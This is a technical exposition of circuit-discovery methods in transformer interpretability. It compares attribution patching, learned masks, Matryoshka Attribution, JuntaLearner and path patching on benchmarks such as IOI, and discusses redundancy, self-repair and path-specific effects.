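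The circuit track of the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues has 12 combinations of model and task. The four models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and the tasks are IOI, addition, subtraction, multiple-choice questions, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. Each method ranks a model's components, and the benchmark keeps the top 0.1%, 0.2% and so on up to 100%, gives the others their counterfactual values, and measures faithfulness at each size. The main score, CPR, is the area under the resulting curve. A random ranking gets about 0.25, and circuits that matched the full model at every size would get about 1.

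Arora and colleagues ran many methods on the benchmark's validation set. The table shows the average CPR when the components are whole attention heads and MLPs, and the number of passes per task (forward for exact patching, backward for the rest). The averages for exact patching are calculated from their results for each task.

| Method | Average CPR | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact denoising | 0.28 | 63,000–144,000 |
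| Attribution patching | 0.46 | 100–1,000 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 0.82 | 500–5,000 |
| Exact noising | 1.15 | 63,000–144,000 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 1,000–10,000 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 100–1,000 |
| Learned masks (Node Pruning) | 1.35 | 3,000 |
| Learned masks (sigmoid) | 1.48 | 3,000 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 2.06 | 500 |

Exact noising and exact denoising have no approximation error, but noising scores 1.15 and denoising barely beats chance. The IOI results in the previous section suggest why denoising does so poorly. Previous-token and induction heads have a PIE near zero, so denoising ranks them low, and the heads that depend on them then receive the wrong inputs in all but the largest circuits. Integrated gradients with 10 steps also beats exact noising, so its advantage can't come from estimating the NIE more accurately.

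Plain attribution patching seems to score low mostly because of MLPs. Arora and colleagues found that the weak gradient methods disagreed with Matryoshka Attribution about the MLPs but not about the attention heads. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked only attention heads, on five tasks in each of three models, and EAP did much better. They averaged faithfulness over circuit sizes, with more weight on small circuits and no credit for faithfulness above 1. Exact noising scored 0.59, EAP 0.53 and EAP-IG 0.48. These rankings put heads that support the right answer first and heads that oppose it last. When they ranked heads by absolute score, as Syed and colleagues do with edges, EAP fell to 0.43.

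The gap between gradients and learned masks is wider for edges than for whole components. In tests by Arora and colleagues, EAP-IG with five steps averages 1.56 and Edge Pruning averages 2.53. Changing the backward pass may also help for edges. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports good results on the benchmark from replacing the ordinary gradients in EAP and EAP-IG with RelP, a relative of AttnLRP.

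### Matryoshka Attribution

Matryoshka Attribution learns a ranking by training masks for circuits of all sizes at once. Each component has a score s, which starts at zero. At every training step, the method draws a random circuit size k and gives each component the mask

α = σ(s + c)

where σ again keeps the mask between 0 and 1, and the method chooses c so that the masks add up to k. As in Edge Pruning, the mask then mixes the component's own value with its counterfactual value. Gradient descent adjusts the scores to raise the logit difference. Since c is the same for all components, a larger k raises every mask without changing their order. The smaller circuits therefore fit inside the larger ones like Russian dolls, and the method needs no separate penalty for size.

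Arora and colleagues prove that, with plain gradient descent, the expected result of the first training step is a version of integrated gradients that gives more weight to the middle of the path. Later steps compute gradients with some components already mostly removed, so these gradients can reflect what the other components are doing. When they accumulated gradients without updating the masks in one test, the average CPR was 1.33, about the same as for integrated gradients, compared with 2.06 for the full method. Updating the masks therefore accounts for most of the gain.

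Other learned masks can score closer to Matryoshka Attribution than the table shows. A mask is normally trained for one circuit size, but the benchmark tests ten. When Arora and colleagues trained separate masks for different sizes and used the best fit for each, both mask methods came within 0.21 of Matryoshka Attribution on the test set, but used roughly 50 times as much compute.

For edge circuits, Matryoshka Attribution leads the official leaderboard with a score of 5.6, and the next entry scores 1.95. A perfect copy of the model would score 1. On IOI in GPT-2 small, its validation score is 10.59, which means that its normalised logit difference, averaged over circuit sizes, is more than ten times the full model's. Training rewards a larger logit difference without limit, so it favours leaving out anything that opposes the right answer, including parts that the model uses.

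Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who propose a competing method, argue that most of the lead comes from this overshoot. The benchmark has a second measure that penalises any departure from the full model, above or below. On a version where higher is better and 12 is the maximum, their method scores 9.1 and Matryoshka Attribution scores 1.0. Arora and colleagues acknowledge the problem with CPR and also measure how often a circuit favours the right answer, giving more weight to small circuits. By this measure, Matryoshka Attribution averages 0.47 on the test set, and integrated gradients with 10 steps has the same average on the validation set. Matryoshka Attribution is good at finding components that can raise the right answer's score, but its lead in CPR doesn't show that its circuits describe the model better.

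### Combining scores with pruning

Since EAP is fast and learned masks are more faithful, researchers have combined them. Syed and colleagues ran ACDC on the edges EAP had kept for the Python task and recovered the known circuit better than with EAP alone. In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) use EAP with a low threshold to discard the least promising edges, then run Edge Pruning on the rest, with EAP's scores as the starting point for the masks. They tested this on IOI in GPT-2 small, with circuits that keep about 6% of the edges.

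| Method | Accuracy against the hand-made circuit | Logit difference | KL divergence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.698 | 3.13 | not reported | 4 seconds |
| Edge Pruning | 0.772 | 3.48 | 0.190 | 49 minutes |
| Hybrid | 0.759 | 3.42 | 0.188 | 26 minutes |

The hybrid takes 46% less time than Edge Pruning, with little loss in quality. It also keeps all four S-inhibition heads, some of which EAP drops when the circuit has to be small. Gu and colleagues explain that these heads work with others and so matter little individually. But Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured NIE exactly and found that S-inhibition head 8.6 had the highest of all 144 heads, so such a head can matter individually, at least when the counterfactual prompt uses unrelated names. EAP may instead underestimate these heads because they act on the attention of later heads, where softmax can flatten the gradient, or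 because it divides each head's effect among many edges. The hybrid would help in either case, since a low threshold keeps edges that EAP has scored too low.

### When a quick ranking is enough

Attribution is most useful for large models and fine-grained graphs. Patching every head exactly takes seconds to minutes on GPT-2 small, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues needed up to 97 minutes per task for the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B. Exact patching would need one run per edge for each prompt pair on CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.87 million edges, while EAP still takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

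The estimate is also more accurate when the two prompts produce similar activations. If M in Y = M² falls only from 1 to 0.9, the true change is 0.19 and attribution patching gives 0.20, an error of 5% instead of 100%. The choice of direction also matters less. If M and B in Y = 2M + B + 3MB both fall from 1 to 0.9, the NIE is 0.50 and the PIE is 0.47. An attribution ranking may therefore be enough for prompts that differ in a single word, such as those for subject-verb agreement, provided the skill depends on the changed word.

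When the prompts differ more, a researcher can use attribution to select candidate edges and patch only those. For 100 edges, exact noising and denoising take 200 patched runs per prompt pair, which is feasible even in a large model. The cut-off for selection needs to be low, though, because an edge that scores below it is never patched, even if its true effect is large. In the induction example, a cut-off of 0.5 would discard the previous-token head, whose true effect is 3.95.

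## Why removing one component at a time misses dependencies

Most circuit searches keep a component only if removing it, or estimating the effect of its removal, changes the output. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that this test overlooks real causes in predictable ways. His argument has five premises:

1. Researchers who intervene on models rely on a theory of causation by the philosopher David Lewis. An event E depends on C if E happens when C happens and would not have happened without C.
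2. Circuit searches apply this test to one component at a time, with the model's output as E. They keep the component if the change exceeds some threshold.
3. A component can affect another component that matters to the output without affecting the output itself.
4. If several causes are each enough to produce an effect, removing any one of them changes nothing.
5. A neural network has many components working in parallel and many routes between them, so both situations should be common.

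Removing one component at a time will miss real parts of a mechanism. Lewis noted that C can cause E even when E doesn't depend on C, and he later counted C as a cause whenever a chain of dependences links the two. A search that keeps only components whose individual removal changes the output will miss causes connected to it only through such a chain.

### Non-transitivity

Mueller illustrates the third premise with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. She survives because she ducked, and she ducked because of the boulder. But the boulder didn't cause her to survive, since she would also have lived without it.

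The same thing can happen with numbers. Let A be 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt, and let B = A and C = B − A.

| Intervention | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Set A to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set only B to 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

If component A raises C by 1 through component B and lowers it by 1 directly, removing A leaves C unchanged because the two effects cancel. Measuring each path separately would reveal both effects, which is one reason to work with paths.

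Mueller cites two conditions from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern that together guarantee dependence carries over from A to C. A must be able to bring about every value that B can take, and every route from A to C must go through B. The example meets the first condition but not the second. Mueller expects both to fail in most networks, because each component has many inputs and many routes lead around it. The complete residual stream at one layer is an exception, since everything from earlier layers must pass through it, but it is too large to interpret as a single part.

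Mueller also gives an example from a real model, Pythia 70M. Earlier researchers had looked for the circuit that predicts "4" after a list numbered 1 to 3. Their circuit contained a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing that led into this feature. When Mueller repeated the search with the feature's activation as the output measure, he found features in the first layer that respond to particular numbers, then features for lists of numbers, then features for increasing sequences.

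The original search had clearly left out part of the explanation. The missing effects may have cancelled out, or they may have been too small to pass the threshold. The new search also returned features for numbered citations, which probably reflect the texts in the dataset more than they reflect counting. Keeping every local dependence would make the graph unreadable, so Mueller recommends keeping some and using varied datasets to filter out the rest. He also advises researchers to read each edge as a claim about the two components it joins, not about the output.

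### AND and OR structure

In the standard example of redundant causes, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw stones at a bottle. If both stones hit at once, and either one alone would have broken the bottle, philosophers call it overdetermination. If Suzy's stone hits first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later, they call it preemption, where one cause hides another that would have produced the same result.

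A simple model of two stones hitting at the same time is Y = min(1, M + B), where M and B are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an OR structure because either component alone is enough to produce the output. In an AND structure, Y = M × B, the output needs both. The table also includes a model in which the two contributions add.

| Output | Clean | M removed | B removed | Both removed | NIE of M | PIE of M | INT of M |
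|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR: min(1, M + B) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| AND: M × B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum: M + B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Noising misses both components in the OR structure, and denoising misses both in the AND structure. Mueller therefore recommends running both tests and keeping a component if either one changes the output.

This works for stones that hit together, but it can fail for preemption. Suppose M copies a signal S, which is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt. A backup B supplies whatever is missing, so B = max(0, S − M), and the output is Y = M + B. B is 0 on both prompts, so exchanging its two values changes nothing and its NIE and PIE are both 0. Noising M doesn't change the output either, because B rises to 1. The output falls to 0 only when both M and B are removed from the clean run.

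Mueller writes that a search would still find the preempting cause and miss only the backup. In this example, noising misses both, so his claim holds only if the backup compensates partly rather than fully.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that this problem also affects methods other than patching. A silent backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as an irrelevant component, so no score based only on these measurements of the intact model can distinguish the two. In the example, a third head that always adds 0 to Y would give the same measurements as B.

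Mueller considers two objections. The first is that a fast search is worth missing a few components. He replies that models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, in which case the search would consistently miss the more redundant kinds. The second is that the examples are all-or-nothing, while effects in a network vary in degree. He replies that a strong effect of A on B and a strong effect of B on C can still combine into a weak effect of A on C. Researchers also treat graded effects as all-or-nothing when they apply a threshold.

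He concedes, however, that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Causes in these models often add up, so each one has a measurable effect. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues later found partial redundancy in GPT-2 small on the greater-than task, where the model completes a year. Removing MLP 1 lowered their output measure by 0.37 and removing MLP 2 lowered it by 0.52, but removing both lowered it by 1.11, more than the sum of 0.89. A search over single components would find both MLPs but underestimate their effect.

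### Self-repair in language models

There is better evidence for preemption. When Wang and colleagues removed the three name movers from the IOI circuit, performance dropped only slightly. Gong and colleagues repeated this with their own prompts, and the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

To check that this rise kept the behaviour going, they held the backup heads at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference then fell by another 0.57, only about half of the rise in the backups' contribution, so other components presumably compensated in turn. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

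Researchers call this self-repair, and it isn't limited to one task. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed whole attention layers while a model recalled facts, and found that another layer compensated. They also found that late MLPs lower the score of the most likely token. Training methods that randomly switch off parts of a network could teach it to keep backups, but the compensation also appeared in models trained without them.

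Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of the model's training data. For each head, they used the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest, to measure repair of its actual role rather than noise. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was imperfect, and removing a head usually left a small but noticeable change in the logits. A search with a low enough threshold could therefore detect such a head but would underestimate its importance.

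Layer normalisation may contribute to the repair, but it explains little of what the backup heads do. If removing a head shrinks the residual stream, the rescaling step enlarges everything that remains. When Gong and colleagues kept the scaling factors from the intact model, the backup heads still showed about 80% of their growth in importance.

### Backups or counterweights

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) proposes that some components constantly counteract the signal from an earlier component. On this account, removing the signal also removes the counteraction, which looks like a "backup" component becoming active only after the earlier one fails.

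They test this by changing the signal gradually. The dose λ is 1 when the earlier component has its clean value, −1 when it has its counterfactual value, and 0 halfway between. They claim that a later component's contribution to the answer follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

If own is 0.2 and γ is −0.5, for example, the component lowers the right answer's lead by 0.3 in the clean model and raises it by 0.2 at a dose of 0, even though nothing has switched on in between. A true backup's effect would stay flat at first as the dose falls, then start to rise.

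Ahmad and colleagues studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements as true or false. They fitted lines to the contributions at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used them to predict the contributions at ½ and −½. The lines explained 65 to 91% of the variance at those two doses, depending on the model. Of 81 directions in the models' weights, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of these pushed against the signal. The researchers had selected directions that write words related to truth and falsity, so these proportions may not apply to other components. They also acknowledge that other smooth curves could fit the same points.

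On IOI, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, all with a negative slope. Measurements by Vaidyanathan and colleagues on the same task are broadly consistent with this. The table shows the NIE of several heads before and after removing the three name movers.

| Head | Role | Name movers present | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.25 | 0.27 |
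| 11.2 | Backup | −0.36 | 0.24 |
| 10.2 | Backup | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 10.6 | Backup | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 10.1 | Backup | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 10.10 | Backup | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The two largest changes are in heads that work against the right answer in the intact model, which fits the idea of a counterweight. Heads 10.1 and 10.10 behave much like name movers but hardly change when the name movers are removed. Wang and colleagues selected the backups by the size of their effect after the removal, not by how much it grew, so these two heads may be minor name movers that were active all along.

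The evidence therefore doesn't support the simple view that replacement components are idle in the intact model, at least in this circuit. If the counterweight account holds more widely, compensating components would be detectable before anything is removed. Ahmad and colleagues found that the weights alone partly predict the size of γ, with a rank correlation of 0.73. But apart from the IOI heads, their evidence comes from one task.

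### The effect of removing a set

Whatever the mechanism, the effect of removing a group can differ from the sum of the effects of removing its members. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a formula for the difference. Let Y(C) be the output when every component in the set C takes its counterfactual value, and Y(∅) the output of the clean run. Then

Y(∅) − Y(C) = Σ NIE(M) + Σ xINT(T)

The first sum covers every component M in C. The second covers every subset T of C with at least two members, and xINT(T) is the cross-interaction of that subset. For two components,

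xINT(A, B) = Y(A) + Y(B) − Y(A, B) − Y(∅)

which is the amount by which A's effect grows once B is gone. It is 1 for the OR structure above and −1 for the AND structure. For a larger subset, it is whatever remains of the joint effect after subtracting the members' single effects and the cross-interactions of all smaller subsets.

To prove the formula, Vaidyanathan and colleagues write out every cross-interaction in terms of outputs. Each output for a partly patched set appears equally often with a plus and a minus sign, so these outputs cancel and only Y(∅) and Y(C) remain. The proof makes no assumption about how the model works. It only accounts for the terms that single tests leave out. A set of 26 heads, for example, has 26 single effects and about 67 million cross-interactions.

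Testing pairs as well as single components isn't always enough. If three stones hit the bottle together, it still breaks when any two are removed. The single effects and pairwise cross-interactions are all 0, and the whole effect is in the cross-interaction of all three.

The table gives measured examples from GPT-2 small, calculated from the published values. Each row uses the output measure of its own task.

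| First part | Second part | First alone | Second alone | Both | xINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP 1 | MLP 2 (completing a year) | 0.37 | 0.52 | 1.11 | 0.22 |
| S-inhibition head 8.6 | Induction head 5.5 (IOI) | 1.21 | 1.08 | 1.79 | −0.50 |
| The 26 heads of the IOI circuit | The other 118 heads | 4.75 | 1.44 | 3.68 | −2.52 |

S-inhibition head 8.6 uses information from induction head 5.5, so the two work in series, as in an AND structure. Removing either one makes the other less useful. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found negative cross-interactions for all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a previous-token, induction or duplicate-token head.

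In the last row, patching all 144 heads lowers the logit difference by less than patching only the circuit's 26. This happened on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The other 118 heads help the model while the circuit is intact, since patching them alone lowers the logit difference by 1.44. But when the circuit is patched, they push the model towards the wrong name, and patching them too raises the logit difference by 1.08.

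Faithfulness scores also depend on these interactions, because measuring faithfulness means patching everything outside the circuit at once. Testing those components only one at a time gives no direct evidence about their joint effect.

### Starting from a known part of the circuit

Testing every set of heads isn't feasible. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 trios, only one of which is the three name movers. Wang and colleagues found the backups because they already knew which heads to remove first.

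Gong and colleagues turn this approach into a method called CoAx. A researcher supplies a set of components already known to be important. CoAx measures each remaining component's ablation effect with the known set in place and again with it removed, then ranks components by how much the size of the effect grows. The difference between the two effects contains every cross-interaction between the component and the removed set. For three name movers, there are seven such terms per candidate, which CoAx does not need to measure separately.

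With the name movers as the known set, CoAx ranked the backup heads with an area under the curve of 0.941, where a random ranking would get 0.5. The best score from the intact model was 0.665. Removing other trios that did about the same damage gave only 0.40 on average, so the result depends on removing the right heads. Some other heads still ranked above the backups, and the average precision was only 0.557.

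Gong and colleagues also tried CoAx on induction heads in eight other models. In all eight, adding the heads it selected completed the circuits better than adding random heads. In five, it also did better than adding the heads with the next-highest induction scores. Induction circuits therefore seem to contain heads that matter more after others are removed, although a simple induction score also finds many of them. The method's main limitation is that the primary components must already be known.

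### Witnesses

In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues try to do without a known set. They borrow the idea of a witness from Halpern's work on actual causation, which asks what caused a particular event. A witness is a variable that stays fixed while the suspected cause changes. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle, and Billy's doesn't hit it because Suzy's has already broken it. If we hold fixed that Billy's stone doesn't hit the bottle and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw counts as a cause.

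In a model, the witnesses are components downstream of the patched set M. The researcher pins them to the values they have on the starting prompt, so that they can't compensate. For noising, this gives

NIE(M; W) = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′), W(a))

where W(a) are the witnesses' clean values. In the earlier example with a silent backup, pinning B at 0 and noising M lowers the output from 1 to 0. The NIE of M rises from 0 to 1.

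Pinning B at its clean value doesn't reveal M's effect when both components are active and either alone is enough to produce the output. B's clean value is then 1, so the output stays at 1 whatever happens to M. To find these components, a researcher has to patch both at the same time.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore combine pinning with sampling sets. Their estimand, the witness-integrated set effect (WISE), averages NIE(M; W) over many choices of M and W. The same definition works with the PIE, with the witnesses kept at their counterfactual values.

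In the IOI circuit, the backup name movers have an ordinary NIE of 0.74 and the name movers only 0.14, so ranking by ordinary NIE would put the backups first. Using witnesses reverses the order, with the name movers at 1.16 and the backups at 0.60, which agrees with the roles that Wang and colleagues gave them.

### How JuntaLearner finds sets

Estimating WISE by sampling takes many runs for every component, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues train a method to choose promising sets. JuntaLearner gives each head a number θ, which starts at 0, and then repeats these steps:

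1. Add random noise to every θ and select the k heads with the highest totals as the set M.
2. Choose some of the components downstream of M as witnesses. The researcher decides in advance whether to pin none, half or all of them.
3. Run the model on clean prompts with M patched, the witnesses pinned and everything else free to respond, and record how much the logit difference falls.
4. Adjust each θ by gradient descent so that sets with a large effect become more likely.

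As in DiscoGP, each component is either kept or removed when the model runs, but gradients are computed as if the choice were continuous. Each step samples several sets of components and tests them on the same prompts.

The set size k shrinks during training, going from 20 to 10, 6, 3 and finally 1 on GPT-2 small. Large sets are likely to contain both a component and its backup, so they can reveal effects that appear only when both are missing. Small sets then help to separate important heads from heads that were merely in the same sets as important ones. A stage can end early once the leading heads stop changing.

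JuntaLearner computes the final ranking by adding up the gradients recorded for each head during training, after limiting each step's contribution. It doesn't use θ itself because the training procedure rescales the updates for each head, so a head with a large effect on a few steps can end up with the same θ as one with a small effect on every step.

### How much the set-level search gains

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the method in the earlier comparison of attention-head rankings, which covers five tasks in each of GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Besides faithfulness, they measured how much patching the circuit itself damages the task ("kill"), and that damage minus the average damage to other tasks ("net"). They averaged all three measures over circuit sizes as before, and each has a maximum of 1.

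| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, settings chosen for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact NIE, one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

The most informative comparison is between the second and third rows, where testing heads one at a time does almost as well on average as searching over sets. The first row's better result is probably too optimistic, because its settings were chosen from 24 to 76 configurations per task and model for scoring highest on the same measure.

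The witnesses contribute even less to these results, because the standard setting for all three models pins none of them. Pinning all of them lowered every score on GPT-2 small and Llama. On Qwen3, it raised the net score but lowered the kill and faithfulness scores. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 may have many backup heads with several functions, but they didn't investigate this.

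Training with a shrinking set size beat training on single heads for all three measures on all three models, which they consider the clearest sign that sets matter. But each of these nine differences, as estimated by a statistical model of the training runs, is smaller than its standard deviation, so the evidence that sets help is consistent but weak.

In induction, one of the five tasks, the prompt repeats a block of random words, such as "oak map … rat hat oak map … rat", and the model should continue with "hat". The counterfactual prompt replaces the first "hat" with "cow". On GPT-2 small, exact NIE, EAP and JuntaLearner's standard setting scored within a few hundredths of one another on nearly every task and measure. On Qwen3, the best net score on each of the five tasks came from a setting with pinned witnesses.

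These prompts test only part of the induction mechanism. A previous-token head tags the word after "rat" with "rat", whether that word is "hat" or "cow". Patching the head therefore leaves the match intact, and pinning witnesses or patching larger sets wouldn't change that. A high score on this task mainly shows that a method can find the heads that copy the answer.

JuntaLearner is faster than exact NIE only in large models. On the slowest Llama task, it trained in 14 to 16 minutes, while exact NIE took 97 minutes. On the two smaller models, it was two to eight times slower than exact NIE. The main experiments cover only attention heads, although the year-completion results show that MLPs can be redundant too.

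This approach addresses redundancy, one of the two failures Mueller describes. Pinning handles a backup that responds to a removal, and patching sets handles causes that act side by side. Neither fixes the other failure, non-transitivity, because we still measure every set by its effect on the final answer. If we pin the hiker's ducking, she survives with or without the boulder. In the example C = B − A, pinning B reveals that C rises from 0 to 1 when A falls to 0. This gives A's direct effect, a score of −1, but doesn't show that A also produces B. To discover that, a researcher has to make B the output measure and search again, as Mueller did with the counting feature, and repeat this for every intermediate component she wants to explain.

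## From edges to paths

An edge effect is the change in the output when one component reads a counterfactual value from one earlier component. A path effect, or path-specific effect, is the change in the output when counterfactual information travels along one chain of edges while every other chain carries clean information. Path effects are harder to measure because each component in the middle of the path needs two versions of its output, a counterfactual one for the next component on the path and a clean one for everything else that reads it.

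### Changing one path at a time

In the earlier example of effects that cancel, A is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt. B = A and C = B − A, so A affects C both directly and through B.

| What the researcher patches | A as B reads it | A as C reads it | B as C reads it | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The node A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The path A→B→C | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
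| The path A→C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

To patch the path A→B→C, she changes only the copy of A that B reads, recomputes B, and passes the new B only to C. She holds everything else fixed, including the copy of A that C reads directly. C falls by 1 in the third row and rises by 1 in the fourth, and these changes cancel out when she patches the whole node.

The same procedure works for longer paths. Because each component reads a sum, the researcher only has to pass on the change at each step. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, compute it as

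Δa = a′ − a

Δb = f_b(x_b + Δa) − f_b(x_b)

Δc = f_c(x_c + Δb) − f_c(x_c)

where a′ is the counterfactual output of A, and x_b and x_c are the normal inputs of B and C. Each component runs once more on a slightly changed input, and only the next component on the path receives the difference. In the example above, all three changes are −1.

### Path patching

Wang and colleagues used path patching to find out which earlier heads affect a later head in GPT-2 small. They call the later head the receiver, and the method takes four runs of the model:

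1. Run the model on the clean prompt and on the counterfactual prompt, and save all activations.
2. Run the clean prompt again with the earlier head's output replaced by its counterfactual value and every other head frozen at its clean value. MLPs and layer normalisation respond as usual. Save the value that the receiver would take.
3. Run the clean prompt a last time with the receiver set to this saved value, let everything after it respond, and measure the logit difference.

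Freezing the heads rules out routes through other heads but not through MLPs. Previous-token head 2.2, for example, can reach induction head 5.5 directly or through any combination of the MLPs in layers 2, 3 and 4. The test measures the joint effect of these eight routes, and it also includes every route from the receiver to the output.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of complete paths from input to output. They give each path its own copy of the input. A model with two layers, f₀ and f₁, computes

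f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path, so they number the copies:

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

A researcher patches the path through both layers by setting x₃ to the counterfactual input and leaving the other three copies clean. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that the result is Pearl's path-specific effect for a deterministic system.

To test a claim that only certain paths matter, researchers list those paths, give all the others counterfactual inputs at once, and measure how much the model's loss changes.

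One of their tests examined the standard account of induction in a model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. Head 0.0 was the previous-token head, and heads 1.5 and 1.6 were the induction heads. ACDC later found the same three heads in a model of this design. The data were 100,000 web texts, with other random texts as counterfactuals. Giving counterfactual inputs to every path through the two induction heads changed the loss by 0.702 per token on average, which they count as 0% explained. A claim explains 100% if the loss stays the same on every token.

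The table shows the results for text of the form "A B … A", where the induction heads attend from the second A to B.

| Input of the induction heads | Paths in the simple account | Explained | Paths in the revised account | Explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values | B directly | 64.1% | Also B through any first-layer head | 86.2% |
| Queries | The second A directly | 48.7% | Also the second A through any first-layer head | 72.6% |
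| Keys | Any token up to B, through the previous-token head | 53.3% | Only B and the token before it through the previous-token head, but also the token before B through any first-layer head | 55.8% |
| All three | All of the above | 28.2% | All of the above | 48.6% |

The combined figures are lower because each of the other rows restricts only one of the three inputs. The extra paths helped with values and queries because several first-layer heads attend partly to their own position and so pass on a transformed copy of the current token.

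They helped much less with the keys, which depend on the previous-token skill. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that the induction heads also use information from before the previous token. This fits the replication by Scherlis, in which letting an induction head match two tokens in a row recovered another 10% of its effect. But the measure counts every change in the loss, whether up or down, so an account that is right on average can still score low.

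### The recanting witness

Before anyone applied path effects to language models, causal researchers found a case in which experiments can't measure these effects. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) describes patients who take the AIDS drug AZT. The drug can cause pneumonia, which patients treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which they treat with painkillers. AZT, pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers all affect survival directly, but headaches don't.

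Suppose a researcher wants to know how the drug would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. She has to block the path from the drug through pneumonia and antibiotics to survival, but leave open the path from pneumonia straight to survival. She therefore needs two values for the same patient's pneumonia. She uses the value with the drug to calculate pneumonia's direct effect on survival, and the value without the drug to determine which antibiotics the patient would take.

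Avin and colleagues call pneumonia a recanting witness here, meaning a variable that lies on both the target path and a rival path to the same outcome. They prove that when there is one, controlled experiments can't in general determine the path effect. Like a witness who changes their story, pneumonia would have to respond as if the patient had taken the drug on one path and had not on the other, but no patient can do both. Painkillers don't cause this problem in the example, because headaches affect survival only through them. Robins and colleagues propose an approach to mediation that avoids combining two incompatible histories of one patient. They prove that this approach stays closely tied to the older one except when there is a recanting witness.

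Recanting witnesses occur throughout a transformer. In the text "START A B C A", the previous-token head adds a tag for A to the vector at B. The induction head uses this vector to compute both its keys and its values, and later components can read the vector too. If the target path runs through the keys, the route through the values is a rival path. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the residual stream creates such rival paths for every component that a researcher might patch.

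A model is easier to study than a patient because researchers can run it on both prompts, then give the keys the vector from one prompt and the values the vector from the other. This lets them compute the path effect exactly. But it may put the model in a state that no single prompt produces, and the effects of different paths need not add up.

Let R be 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt, with V = R and Y = R × V. Patching only the direct path from R to Y lowers Y from 1 to 0, and so does patching only the path through V. The two effects add up to 2, but the total effect is 1. If Y were R + V instead, each path would contribute 1 and the total effect would be 2. Avin and colleagues note that path effects can be determined in linear models even with a recanting witness.

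### Whether path patching only tests edges

*Skill Path* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the published version of an earlier preprint on language skills, argues that path patching can't avoid preemption or non-transitivity because it can still only ablate the activation of a single node or edge.

This reasonably describes how Wang and colleagues used the method, since they changed one head and measured its effect through one receiver. Brunello and colleagues similarly object that existing path patching changes a set of paths that share certain edges.

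But it doesn't apply to the general method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which can change a single path of any length or many paths at once. Brunello and colleagues acknowledge that this method matches their own definition of a path's contribution. In the table for A, B and C above, patching each path separately reveals the two effects that cancel.

Path patching can also reveal a backup component that is normally inactive. In the earlier example, Y = M + B, and the backup B supplies whatever M doesn't. Noising M as a node leaves the output at 1, because B rises from 0 to 1. Patching only the direct path from M to Y lowers the output to 0, and patching only the path through B raises it to 2. Path patching still misses two active components when either one would be enough, unless the researcher patches the paths of both together.

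Chen and colleagues also ablate edges in their search. In their preprint, the algorithm removes one edge at a time and restores it if the model's top token changes. The published version uses ACDC by default. They look for paths only after this search, by checking which chains of edges remain for many prompts. If the search wrongly removes an edge, it also loses every path through that edge.

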